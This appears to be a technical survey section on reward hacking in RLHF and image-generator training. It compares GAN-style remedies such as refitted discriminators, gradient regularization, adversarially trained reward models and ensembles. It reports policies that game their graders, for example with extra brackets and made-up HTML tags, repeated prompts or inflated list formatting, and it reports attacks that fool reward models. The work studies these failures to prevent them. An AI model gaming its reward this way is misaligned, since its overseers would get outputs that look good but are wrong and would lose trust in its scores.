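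The discriminator may also learn the expert's style instead of competence. When Fanconi and colleagues labelled every expert answer as good and every policy answer as bad, a small model reached only 31% accuracy on the mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 56% when they also labelled a policy answer as good if its final result matched the expert's. Because both the good and bad examples then included text from the policy, the discriminator could no longer rely on recognizing the writer. But the labels now depend partly on correctness, so the method is no longer pure imitation. VARL uses correctness more directly, through its verifier. In the bug-fixing test, training on the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy.

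Imitation was the better target for one policy model but not for another. Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies without a discriminator, directly on the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the policy trained on these scores won 73.8% of comparisons with the original, while the PARED policy won 85.8%. When the policy was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the version trained on the scores won 75.9% and the PARED version won 61.8%.

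Refitting can't correct errors in whatever the discriminator takes as given, either. PARED's refits change the 44 weights but not the Gemma model that supplies two of the features. If a policy learned to produce poor answers that Gemma scored the same as the expert's, those answers would match the demonstrations on both features, and refitting would not expose them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that updating evaluators alongside policies is not enough if both converge on a better-hidden form of reward hacking.

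Some methods adapt the reward during training without making imitation the goal. Baldo and colleagues used changing penalties, but human preferences still defined most of the reward. *CoRe* (2026) refits a video reward model on the generator's latest output, using a loss that compares three kinds of sample so that the model keeps measuring quality.

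## Image generators trained against preference scorers and discriminators

In text-to-image training, the policy makes images, as in a GAN, so a critic's gradient can reach it through every pixel. But the critic is often a frozen model of human preferences, as in RLHF. Researchers can therefore try frozen and refitted critics, with and without using their gradients, on the same kind of generator.

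Most of these generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models, in which a neural network calculates each denoising step from the current image and the prompt. Popular critics include PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which were trained on people's choices between images. Other critics check a single property. For example, a text-recognition (OCR) program can test whether the image contains the requested words.

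### Following the gradient or learning from scores

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which passes the scorer's gradient back through the finished image and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO, which uses only the final score. Each denoising step is partly random, so DDPO can calculate the step's probability and make the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. For a 512 by 512 colour image, DRaFT receives a gradient of 786,432 numbers from the scorer, while DDPO receives one number. DDPO also works with scorers that have no usable gradient, such as an OCR program.

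According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), gradient methods and score methods both estimate how to steer each denoising step towards a higher reward. Gradient methods calculate this direction from the reward's slope, while score methods infer it from the rewards of sampled images.

Fine-tuning an image generator with DDPO or DRaFT can lead to overoptimization. In one DDPO run with ImageReward as the reward and the prompt "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images. One generator trained with DRaFT collapsed to producing a single kind of high-reward image.

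In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe reinforcement learning from scores as less prone to overoptimization but less sample-efficient. The advantage depends on how training uses the scores. When they raised the number of updates per round of sampling from 2 to 100, DDPO learned faster but did worse on reward models not used in training.

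Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare exploiting a reward model through its gradients to an adversarial attack on a classifier. They fine-tuned a generator on HPS and measured how far a small change to its images could lower the reward. The larger this drop, the lower the images scored on PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The measurements came from successive stages of training, so anything else that changed steadily during training could also produce such correlations.

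Their remedy is to maximize the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of the image:

min r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖.

The method therefore penalizes the generator for making images where the reward is steep. GAN gradient penalties flatten the critic itself, whereas this method leaves the critic unchanged and steers the generator toward images where the reward is already fairly flat, though the reward can still be wrong there. In an example with DRaFT, ordinary training raised HPS but lowered other scores, while training on the flattened reward raised them all.

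### How generators exploit fixed rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens under different rewards. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, an image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects.
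- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the results began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, but these scored lower for visual appeal. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave more balanced results, but the colours remained unrealistic.

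All four rewards also led the generators to produce distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one distorted image, and checked which image each reward scored higher.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
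| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. None of these rewards reliably penalized distortions such as a third arm, so adding them together could do little to reduce the distortions.

The group's remedy, ArtifactReward, is an extra reward equal to the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on HPS lowered its realism score from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. With the 1-billion-parameter version, HPS alone raised realism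 from 0.355 to 0.452, so a reward can encourage distortions and still improve a weak generator overall. Adding ArtifactReward raised that score to 0.576 but lowered the aesthetic score. ArtifactReward also stays fixed during training, so a generator trained for longer could learn to exploit its errors too.

A KL penalty doesn't correct the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar exploitation at similar rewards. Gao and colleagues saw much the same with language models.

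Better preference data helps, but it may not be enough. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare models' outputs. When they optimized FLUX.2, a leading open generator, against this reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best checkpoint won only 51% of comparisons with the original generator according to one AI judge, and 42% according to another. Adding rewards for following the prompt raised these figures to 64% and 56%.

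The generator still added garbled text and made pictures photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. Ban and colleagues built a detector for each fault. Giving images a bonus for passing the detectors produced a win rate of only 53%. A veto, which cancels any positive preference reward for an image that fails but adds no reward for passing, produced 63%. The veto run did no better overall than the run without detectors, but averaging the weights of the two resulting generators raised the win rate to 66%. In blind votes by Arena users, the averaged generator's Elo rating was 69 points above the original's.

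Researchers disagree about whether a flawed reward causes image generators to collapse to a few images. The DRaFT paper attributes the collapse to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that maximizing expected reward without restriction causes it, whatever the reward. The proof correctly explains the lost variety but not errors such as third arms, which earn high rewards only because the scorer doesn't penalize them.

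### Retraining the reward against reference images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the preference scorer into a discriminator. They noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many excellent images, so they used another generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference images for each prompt as examples of what the reward should favour.

Adv-GRPO trains an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, by reinforcement learning, with PickScore as the initial scorer. It tracks the average scores of the generated and reference images. If the generated images score higher on average, the method treats this as a sign of exploitation and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score references above generated images. The generator then continues training against the retrained scorer.

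An OCR program can't learn from reference images in this way, so for that reward Mao and colleagues used a weighted sum of OCR accuracy and each image's similarity to a reference image, without adversarial training. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common set of features.

The new method and Flow-GRPO, which trains the same generator on the fixed rewards, had nearly identical automatic scores, with 22.78 and 22.82 on PickScore and 0.91 for both on OCR accuracy. But 12 evaluators clearly preferred the new method's images, so generators with nearly the same reward can evidently differ greatly in quality. The evaluators compared images for 100 prompts per reward, and the new method won 70.0% of comparisons on image quality in the PickScore experiment and 85.3% on aesthetics in the OCR experiment.

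Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, training with PickScore improved aesthetics but still reduced image quality, and training with OCR made images match their prompts better but slightly reduced their aesthetic appeal.

They therefore replaced the preference scorer with a discriminator built on DINOv2, a network that learned general image features without labels. DINOv2 stays frozen, and only a small layer on top learns to separate references from generated images. The discriminator scores both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, so local faults can affect the reward. The generator trained with it beat the original on prompt matching, quality and aesthetics, with a 72.4% win rate on the last. OCR accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.69, well below the 0.91 from optimizing it directly, because rewarding a general resemblance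 to good images gives the generator little incentive to spell words correctly.

The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so some of the improvement might come from imitating it rather than from adversarial training. But the DINOv2 version also won more than 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against a generator fine-tuned directly on reference images, so access to those images can't explain all of the improvement. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of retraining the discriminator. Doing so would require a comparison with the same discriminator trained once and then frozen.

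A reward model can also be retrained less often. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (*Fake it till You Make it*, 2025) trained a discriminator to tell 500 target images from a generator's output. They fine-tuned the generator on images the discriminator had ranked, then retrained the discriminator for the next round. They report results comparable to or better than a method that used a million human preference labels.

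### A discriminator trained once and then frozen

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, did freeze their discriminator. They worked with four generators that make an ImageNet picture from a class label instead of a text prompt. For each one, they trained a discriminator to separate real photographs from the generator's images, then used its raw score r as a fixed reward. The generator trains to maximize

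E[r(x)] − (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ p_base),

where p_base is the original generator, so λ is the inverse of the usual penalty strength β.

As in the ideal case worked out for RLHF, a perfect discriminator would make the generator match the real data exactly at λ = 1, and a larger λ would overshoot. If a kind of image is twice as common in the real data as in the generator's output, its weight should double, but λ = 10 would multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

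The discriminator is a single linear layer on top of frozen DINOv2 features, so it can't use any difference between real and generated images that those features don't capture. This changes the training target slightly. Ideal training would make the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL divergence, that gives its images the same distribution of features as real photographs.

After 10,000 steps of discriminator training, the generator trains for 3,000 steps using adjoint matching, a method that follows the reward's gradient. Without guidance, a common sampling technique that strengthens the effect of the class label, the FID of a generator called SiT fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also measured the distance to real images using features from three other networks. With λ = 1, results improved in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and features, and with the best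 λ, in all 16. With the best guidance setting, they improved in 14, usually by less. Some of these distances use DINOv2 features, on which the reward was trained, so the gains on other networks' features are better evidence. Images from every generator also scored higher on four human-preference scorers not used in training.

This is a frozen critic with gradient access, which sounds like the combination most open to exploitation. The choice of features seems to be the most important safeguard. A discriminator trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on held-out images but was the worst reward tested, presumably because it told the two sets apart by details that have little to do with realism. Fine-tuning all of DINOv2 also worked less well than freezing it when λ was 1. Inception features helped much less than DINOv2 features, even though FID itself uses Inception. For the generator REPA,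 Inception features lowered the FID from 6.43 to 5.68, while DINOv2 features lowered it to 2.14.

The KL penalty also affected the results, which were best with λ between 5 and 10. At 20 the images covered less of the variety in the real data, and by 40 the generator had overfitted to the discriminator's score.

The R1 penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images helps only when the KL penalty is weak. With λ = 10 and no R1, the generator collapsed to a few high-reward images. Adding a small R1 penalty prevented the collapse and gave better results than λ = 1 without R1. But at λ = 1, adding R1 made results worse. One possible explanation is that R1 shrinks the discriminator's scores. If it cut them to a fifth, λ = 10 would have the effect of λ = 2, while λ = 1 would correct too little.

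A frozen discriminator also has an advantage over a reward model because it has trained on both the generator's original images and the real photographs that training moves the generator towards. An RLHF policy, by contrast, can move outside its reward model's training data. R1 regularization also flattens the discriminator's score at the real photographs, where the generator should end up.

The method can also prepare a generator for training on human preferences. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained generators on ImageReward with and without this preparation. The prepared generators scored higher on HPS at similar levels of unwanted change in brightness, saturation and other simple properties. Generators may exploit a preference scorer partly because it is used to repair faults that could be corrected using real photographs.

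### Comparing the designs

The four questions asked of each case at the start separate these designs as follows.

| | Fixed preference scorer | Adv-GRPO with PickScore | Discriminator trained once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the critic change? | No | When generated images outscore references | No |
| What does it represent? | Human preferences | Preferences, corrected by references | Real photographs relative to the original generator |
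| What does the generator receive? | Scores or gradients | Scores | Gradients |
| What limits its movement? | A KL penalty, if used | Limits on each update | A KL penalty |

These projects used different generators and data, so their results can't show which of the four differences matters most. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. The researchers trained FLUX.1, an earlier version of the generator Ban's group used, to imitate 13,000 images from a Google model. They kept the critic's architecture the same but varied whether it was frozen or refitted and whether the generator received gradients or scores. UniGen measures how well images follow prompts, and HPSv3 is a preference scorer that wasn't used in training.

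| Critic | Generator receives | Steps | UniGen | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning) | – | – | 58.2 | 9.28 |
| Frozen | Gradients | 50 | 59.8 | 10.18 |
| Frozen | Gradients | 400 | 58.0 | 8.90 |
| Frozen | Scores | 50 | 55.8 | 8.03 |
| Refitted | Gradients | 400 | 62.2 | 10.82 |
| Refitted | Gradients | 800 | 63.4 | 11.17 |
| Refitted | Scores | 400 | 64.8 | 11.41 |

Refitting the discriminator clearly helped with both gradients and scores. The updates took only 0.8 of the 53 seconds in each training step with gradients. The comparison is imperfect because the frozen critic was trained with a Bradley-Terry loss and the refitted one with the ordinary GAN loss. Ma and colleagues think 13,000 images were too few to train a reliable frozen critic. Beltran-Velez and colleagues' discriminator may have still worked when frozen because it had all of ImageNet to train on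 and could adjust only a single layer.

Training the generator on the critic's scores instead of its gradients did not prevent it from failing when the critic was frozen. With a refitted critic, the score-trained generator came close to its best results within 50 steps but collapsed after about 450, while the gradient-trained generator was still improving at 2,000. Leaving out samples that had moved unusually far from the reference generator let the score-trained generator reach 800 steps without collapsing.

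The choice of discriminator mattered more when the generator was trained with gradients than with scores. Across three discriminator designs, HPSv3 ranged from 10.28 to 12.35 with gradients, but only from 11.30 to 11.41 with scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that a generator trained with gradients can overfit to quirks in a discriminator's features, and that using scores reduces this risk.

Ma and colleagues also tested a refitted discriminator as a safeguard for a frozen reward. Following HPSv3's gradient alone gave an HPSv3 score of 12.21 and a UniGen score of 58.5. Adding the discriminator raised both, to 12.94 and 60.9. They describe this as solving reward hacking, but the UniGen score was still below the 62.2 reached with the discriminator alone, so the frozen reward still did some harm.

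## GAN remedies applied to reward models and policies

Each GAN remedy needs some adaptation before it can work on a reward model for text, whereas image researchers could borrow GAN methods almost unchanged. Researchers have tested some of these adaptations much more than others.

### Smooth critics over text

A gradient penalty requires an input that can change by small amounts, but tokens are discrete. However, a reward model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score is a differentiable function of those numbers. The penalty therefore has to act on the embeddings or on the hidden states of later layers. Spectral normalization acts on weight matrices, which reward models also have, but a transformer's attention layers multiply parts of their input by each other. Normalizing the weights alone therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on how steeply the score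 changes with the embeddings.

Many of the benefits of limiting the slope of a GAN's critic don't carry over to RLHF. WGAN-GP and spectral normalization help keep the critic's gradient useful to the generator, but a policy that learns only from scores never receives that gradient. Gradient penalties also help training converge, but only while the critic is still learning, so a frozen reward model doesn't provide this benefit.

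A slope limit would still cap how much a small edit can raise the score, so a policy could not gain ten points by adding a few odd tokens. But small edits to text can matter a great deal. Suppose that replacing any token moves its embedding by a distance of 1, and that the reward model's Lipschitz constant is 1. Getting one digit of a calculation wrong can then lower the score by at most 1 point. Rewriting 400 tokens in a style the reward model overrates moves the answer by √400, or 20, and can raise the score by up to 20 points. Tightening the limit reduces both maximum changes in proportion.

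Nobody seems to have published a direct test of spectral normalization or an input-gradient penalty on an RLHF reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with one output for quality and another for length, then discards the length output. It does normalize the weights of the output layers, but to stop the quality weights from shrinking to zero, not to limit the reward's slope.

A closer relative appears in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026). One of its methods shifts the embeddings of each training pair by up to a distance ε in a direction that raises the reward model's loss, and trains on the shifted pair as well as the original. For small ε, the worst such loss is about

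L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖,

so the method approximately penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings.

Unlike a GAN's penalty, this method hardly penalizes a steep score when the preferred answer is already far ahead. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss equals the slope of the score difference multiplied by the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong answer, which is only 1.8% when the preferred answer leads by 4 points. The method also acts only at the training answers, not at the answers the policy produces later. Tamber and colleagues found that it made their reward models a little harder to fool, but they did not train a policy against a reward model that used this method alone.

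### Keeping the policy where the reward is flat

Instead of smoothing the reward model, a developer can keep the policy away from places where the reward is steep. Kim and Sim did this for images by penalizing the reward's slope at each generated picture. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did it for language models by penalizing a different slope, that of the average reward with respect to the policy's own weights. If φ stands for those weights and J(φ) for the average reward, the policy maximizes

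J(φ) − (γ/2) · ‖∇J(φ)‖².

The penalty favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model is also more accurate there. If small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward, then small changes to the policy's answers shouldn't either. They also assume that the true reward is smooth, so that two answers a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When the reward model scores two such answers more than K points apart, and K is greater than Lδ, it must be wrong about the size of the difference. If a fraction P of the policy's answer pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

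2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. That is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random, but the actual excess could be larger.

Steepness implies error, but a reward model can also be wrong where it is flat, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such a region. This might happen with a reward model that favours long answers, if its score rises gently with length and then levels off.

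The proof also assumes that answers vary continuously and that the policy's randomness is fixed. A language model can lower its gradient by becoming more certain, even if the rewards don't change. Suppose it chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by 1, and p is the probability of the better one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

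The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. On a summarization task with a gold reward model, the policy's gradient norm, the sharpness of the reward around the policy's weights, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers all fell together late in each stage of training. Anything else that changed over the run could have caused the same pattern. Varying the penalty directly gives better evidence. Stronger regularization lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's answers, in some runs to below its value at the start of training, which did not happen with a KL penalty.

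To apply the penalty, the program calculates the policy's gradient g, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, calculates the gradient again to get g′, and then updates the original weights with

g − γ · (g′ − g)/ε,

where ε sets the size of the trial move. Both calculations use the same sampled answers. In one set of runs this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra cost was negligible.

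Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with a KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. In the chat experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the results against reference answers. In the mathematics experiment, the reward combined points for correct formatting with a grade from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer. The table shows true accuracy for this experiment, not reward. All numbers are percentages.

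| Training | Chat wins, 0.5B | Chat wins, 1.5B | Chat wins, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularization, the policy learned to confuse the grader by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as this began. By the end of training, the larger model was far worse at mathematics than it had been at the start.

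The chat comparison is fairer than the mathematics one because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties, though for the 3B model they tried only two KL strengths and one strength of their own method. They tuned neither penalty in the mathematics runs, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have closed some of the gap. No model in these experiments has more than 3 billion parameters.

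They also tested reference resets, which loosen the KL penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), so i rounds multiply it by exp(i · r/β), as a single round with penalty β/i would. But on the summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL strength matched that. A penalty that weakened on the same schedule helped, but less than resets did. The result evidently depends on the path training takes as well as the optimum it is heading for. Resets made no difference for the strongest of the four models.

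A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving in any direction, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Gradient regularization lets the policy move any distance as long as the reward stays flat. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that gradient regularization could replace the KL penalty entirely, but the KL penalty still offers some protection against a reward that is flat and wrong, since it limits how far the policy can drift into such a region. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes another substitute, which measures the policy's drift in the reward model's internal representation instead of in token probabilities, and presents this as less restrictive than the KL penalty.

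### Training the reward model on its own exploits

Adversarial training of a reward model needs a source of labels for the answers that fool it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, get their labels from a second reward model. They train a policy to write answers that the target reward model likes and the second one hates. When the target scores an answer above its average for the starting model on that prompt, the policy earns

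R_target − λ · R_second,

with λ around 10. Otherwise it earns a much lower reward. The program keeps only the answers on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers. It then pairs each one with an above-average ordinary answer, labels the ordinary answer as preferred, adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch.

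Human judges confirmed that most of these labels were right, even for leading reward models. They checked 50 pairs per method, and an attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the answer they thought worse. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% on a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% on a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The 70B model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model rewarded answers without punctuation.

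Ordinary overoptimization produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues note that overoptimized policies often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The deliberate search therefore finds much worse answers than ordinary RLHF usually produces, so training on them may not help with the milder exploits.

In runs with human preference data, AI judges found that policies trained against the new reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. Peak quality in the gold-model experiment rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline. The method used three times as many GPU-hours as standard RLHF (672 against 224). Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were so alike that the reward model overfitted to them.

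After two rounds, the attack stopped working, which is a better result than Nguyen and colleagues had with their digit classifiers. But it shows only that one kind of attack no longer succeeds. The search relies on a second reward model disagreeing with the first, so it can't find an error that both models share.

Tamber and colleagues tested whether resistance to one attack carries over to others. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models in several ways and attacked each by editing an answer that people had rejected until it outscored the preferred one. A separate attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeded if the score rose. These are the percentages of successful attacks:

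| Reward model's extra training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Several methods combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

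Training on one attack did not reliably protect against the others. Training on token swaps, for instance, hardly reduced the success of inserted sentences. Success rates were high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 versions in each. Plausible word swaps nearly always succeeded eventually, but the combined training raised the average number of edits they needed from 49 to 83. Some of those successes may not be errors, since swapping that many words could turn a bad answer into a good one.

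The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against two with combined adversarial training, one at medium strength and one at high strength. The high-strength reward model had a worse loss on held-out human comparisons, the usual test, than the ordinary one, but it trained a better policy. At a KL penalty of 0.02, an AI judge preferred that policy's answers 45.8% of the time and the ordinary policy's 38.9%, with the rest tied. At 0.01 the margin was smaller, 46.5% to 42.5%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policy trained against the high-strength model also moved less far from its starting point.

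The gains are modest, and no people judged the answers, but the result fits the evidence from robust image classifiers that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a critic withstands optimization. The ordinary reward model may rely on cues that predict human choices among typical answers but are easy to fake. Adversarial training may remove some of those cues, which would lower accuracy on typical answers but help on the answers a policy finds when it optimizes against the model. Medium-strength adversarial training produced about equally good policies without reducing held-out accuracy, so stronger training had no advantage.

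### Several critics at once

GAN researchers began training generators against several discriminators for almost the opposite reason to the one that applies in RLHF. In *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016) were concerned that discriminators could be too harsh. Under the original GAN loss, the generator's signal is proportional to D, the probability that its image is real. Suppose four discriminators give a poor image 0.001 and a fifth gives it 0.3. The average signal is then 0.061, about sixty times what any of the first four would supply alone, so the generator has to fool only one discriminator to learn something useful. On handwritten digits, training converged about twice as fast with five discriminators as with one.

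Durugkar and colleagues could be this lenient because the fooled discriminator soon learns to detect the images that fooled it. They also let the weighting shift towards the harshest discriminator as the generator improved. *Dropout-GAN* (2018) instead ignores a random selection of the discriminators in each batch, so that the generator can't tailor its images to any one of them. This is meant to make the images more varied.

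In RLHF, fooling one reward model out of five is exactly what a developer wants to prevent. Suppose four reward models give a bad answer −1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9, while all five give a decent answer 0.5. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so a policy trained on the average would choose the bad answer. Taking the lowest score avoids this, since the bad answer gets −1. So does subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

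reward = mean − λ · variance.

Here the variance for the bad answer is 16, so even λ = 0.5 lowers its reward to −7.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules in a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, using five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the average still led to overoptimization, while the other two rules showed none. In reinforcement learning, those two rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's performance.

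In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. For two of their three tasks, they used human preferences instead of a gold model's. They compared ensembles whose reward models shared a pretrained language model and differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose models were each pretrained from scratch. All the reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time.

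In best-of-n summarization, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Summaries chosen by an ensemble of five reward models won 87.3% of the time when the models shared pretraining and 90% when they were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data picked the winners, so these numbers may be too high, but a language model that had not seen that data also favoured the ensembles.

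Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against one, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. On a summarization task, summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of errors. All five reward models gave these changes high scores, so neither penalizing disagreement nor taking the lowest score could correct the problem.

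A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If m reward models are equally noisy and every pair has errors with correlation η, they are worth only

m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With η = 0.5, five reward models are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging n reward models brings the resulting policy's true reward towards the ideal, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, but that can happen only if the errors average out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that correlated judges add votes without adding as much information.

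Using different families of models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned mathematics from the average verdict of four language models: the policy's own model and three from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average verdict kept rising. The experiment used the average, the most exploitable of the three rules, so it doesn't show that a stricter rule would have failed too.

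Pretraining each reward model separately takes a lot of compute, and designs that use less give up some variety. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several output layers to one shared network and takes the lowest score. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models this closely related share many of their errors.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that it had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05) on answers from the starting model, but a strong negative one (−0.70) on their adversarial answers. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise early in training and becomes informative only once the policy's answers have moved away from the starting model's. They used large disagreements to find exploits and retrain the reward model,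 which in their gold-model experiment worked at least as well as training the policy on the average score or penalizing disagreement.

A GAN with several discriminators can recover from an error they all share, because the discriminators keep training. Frozen reward models don't change, so if five of them all score lists too highly, they will do so throughout the policy's training.
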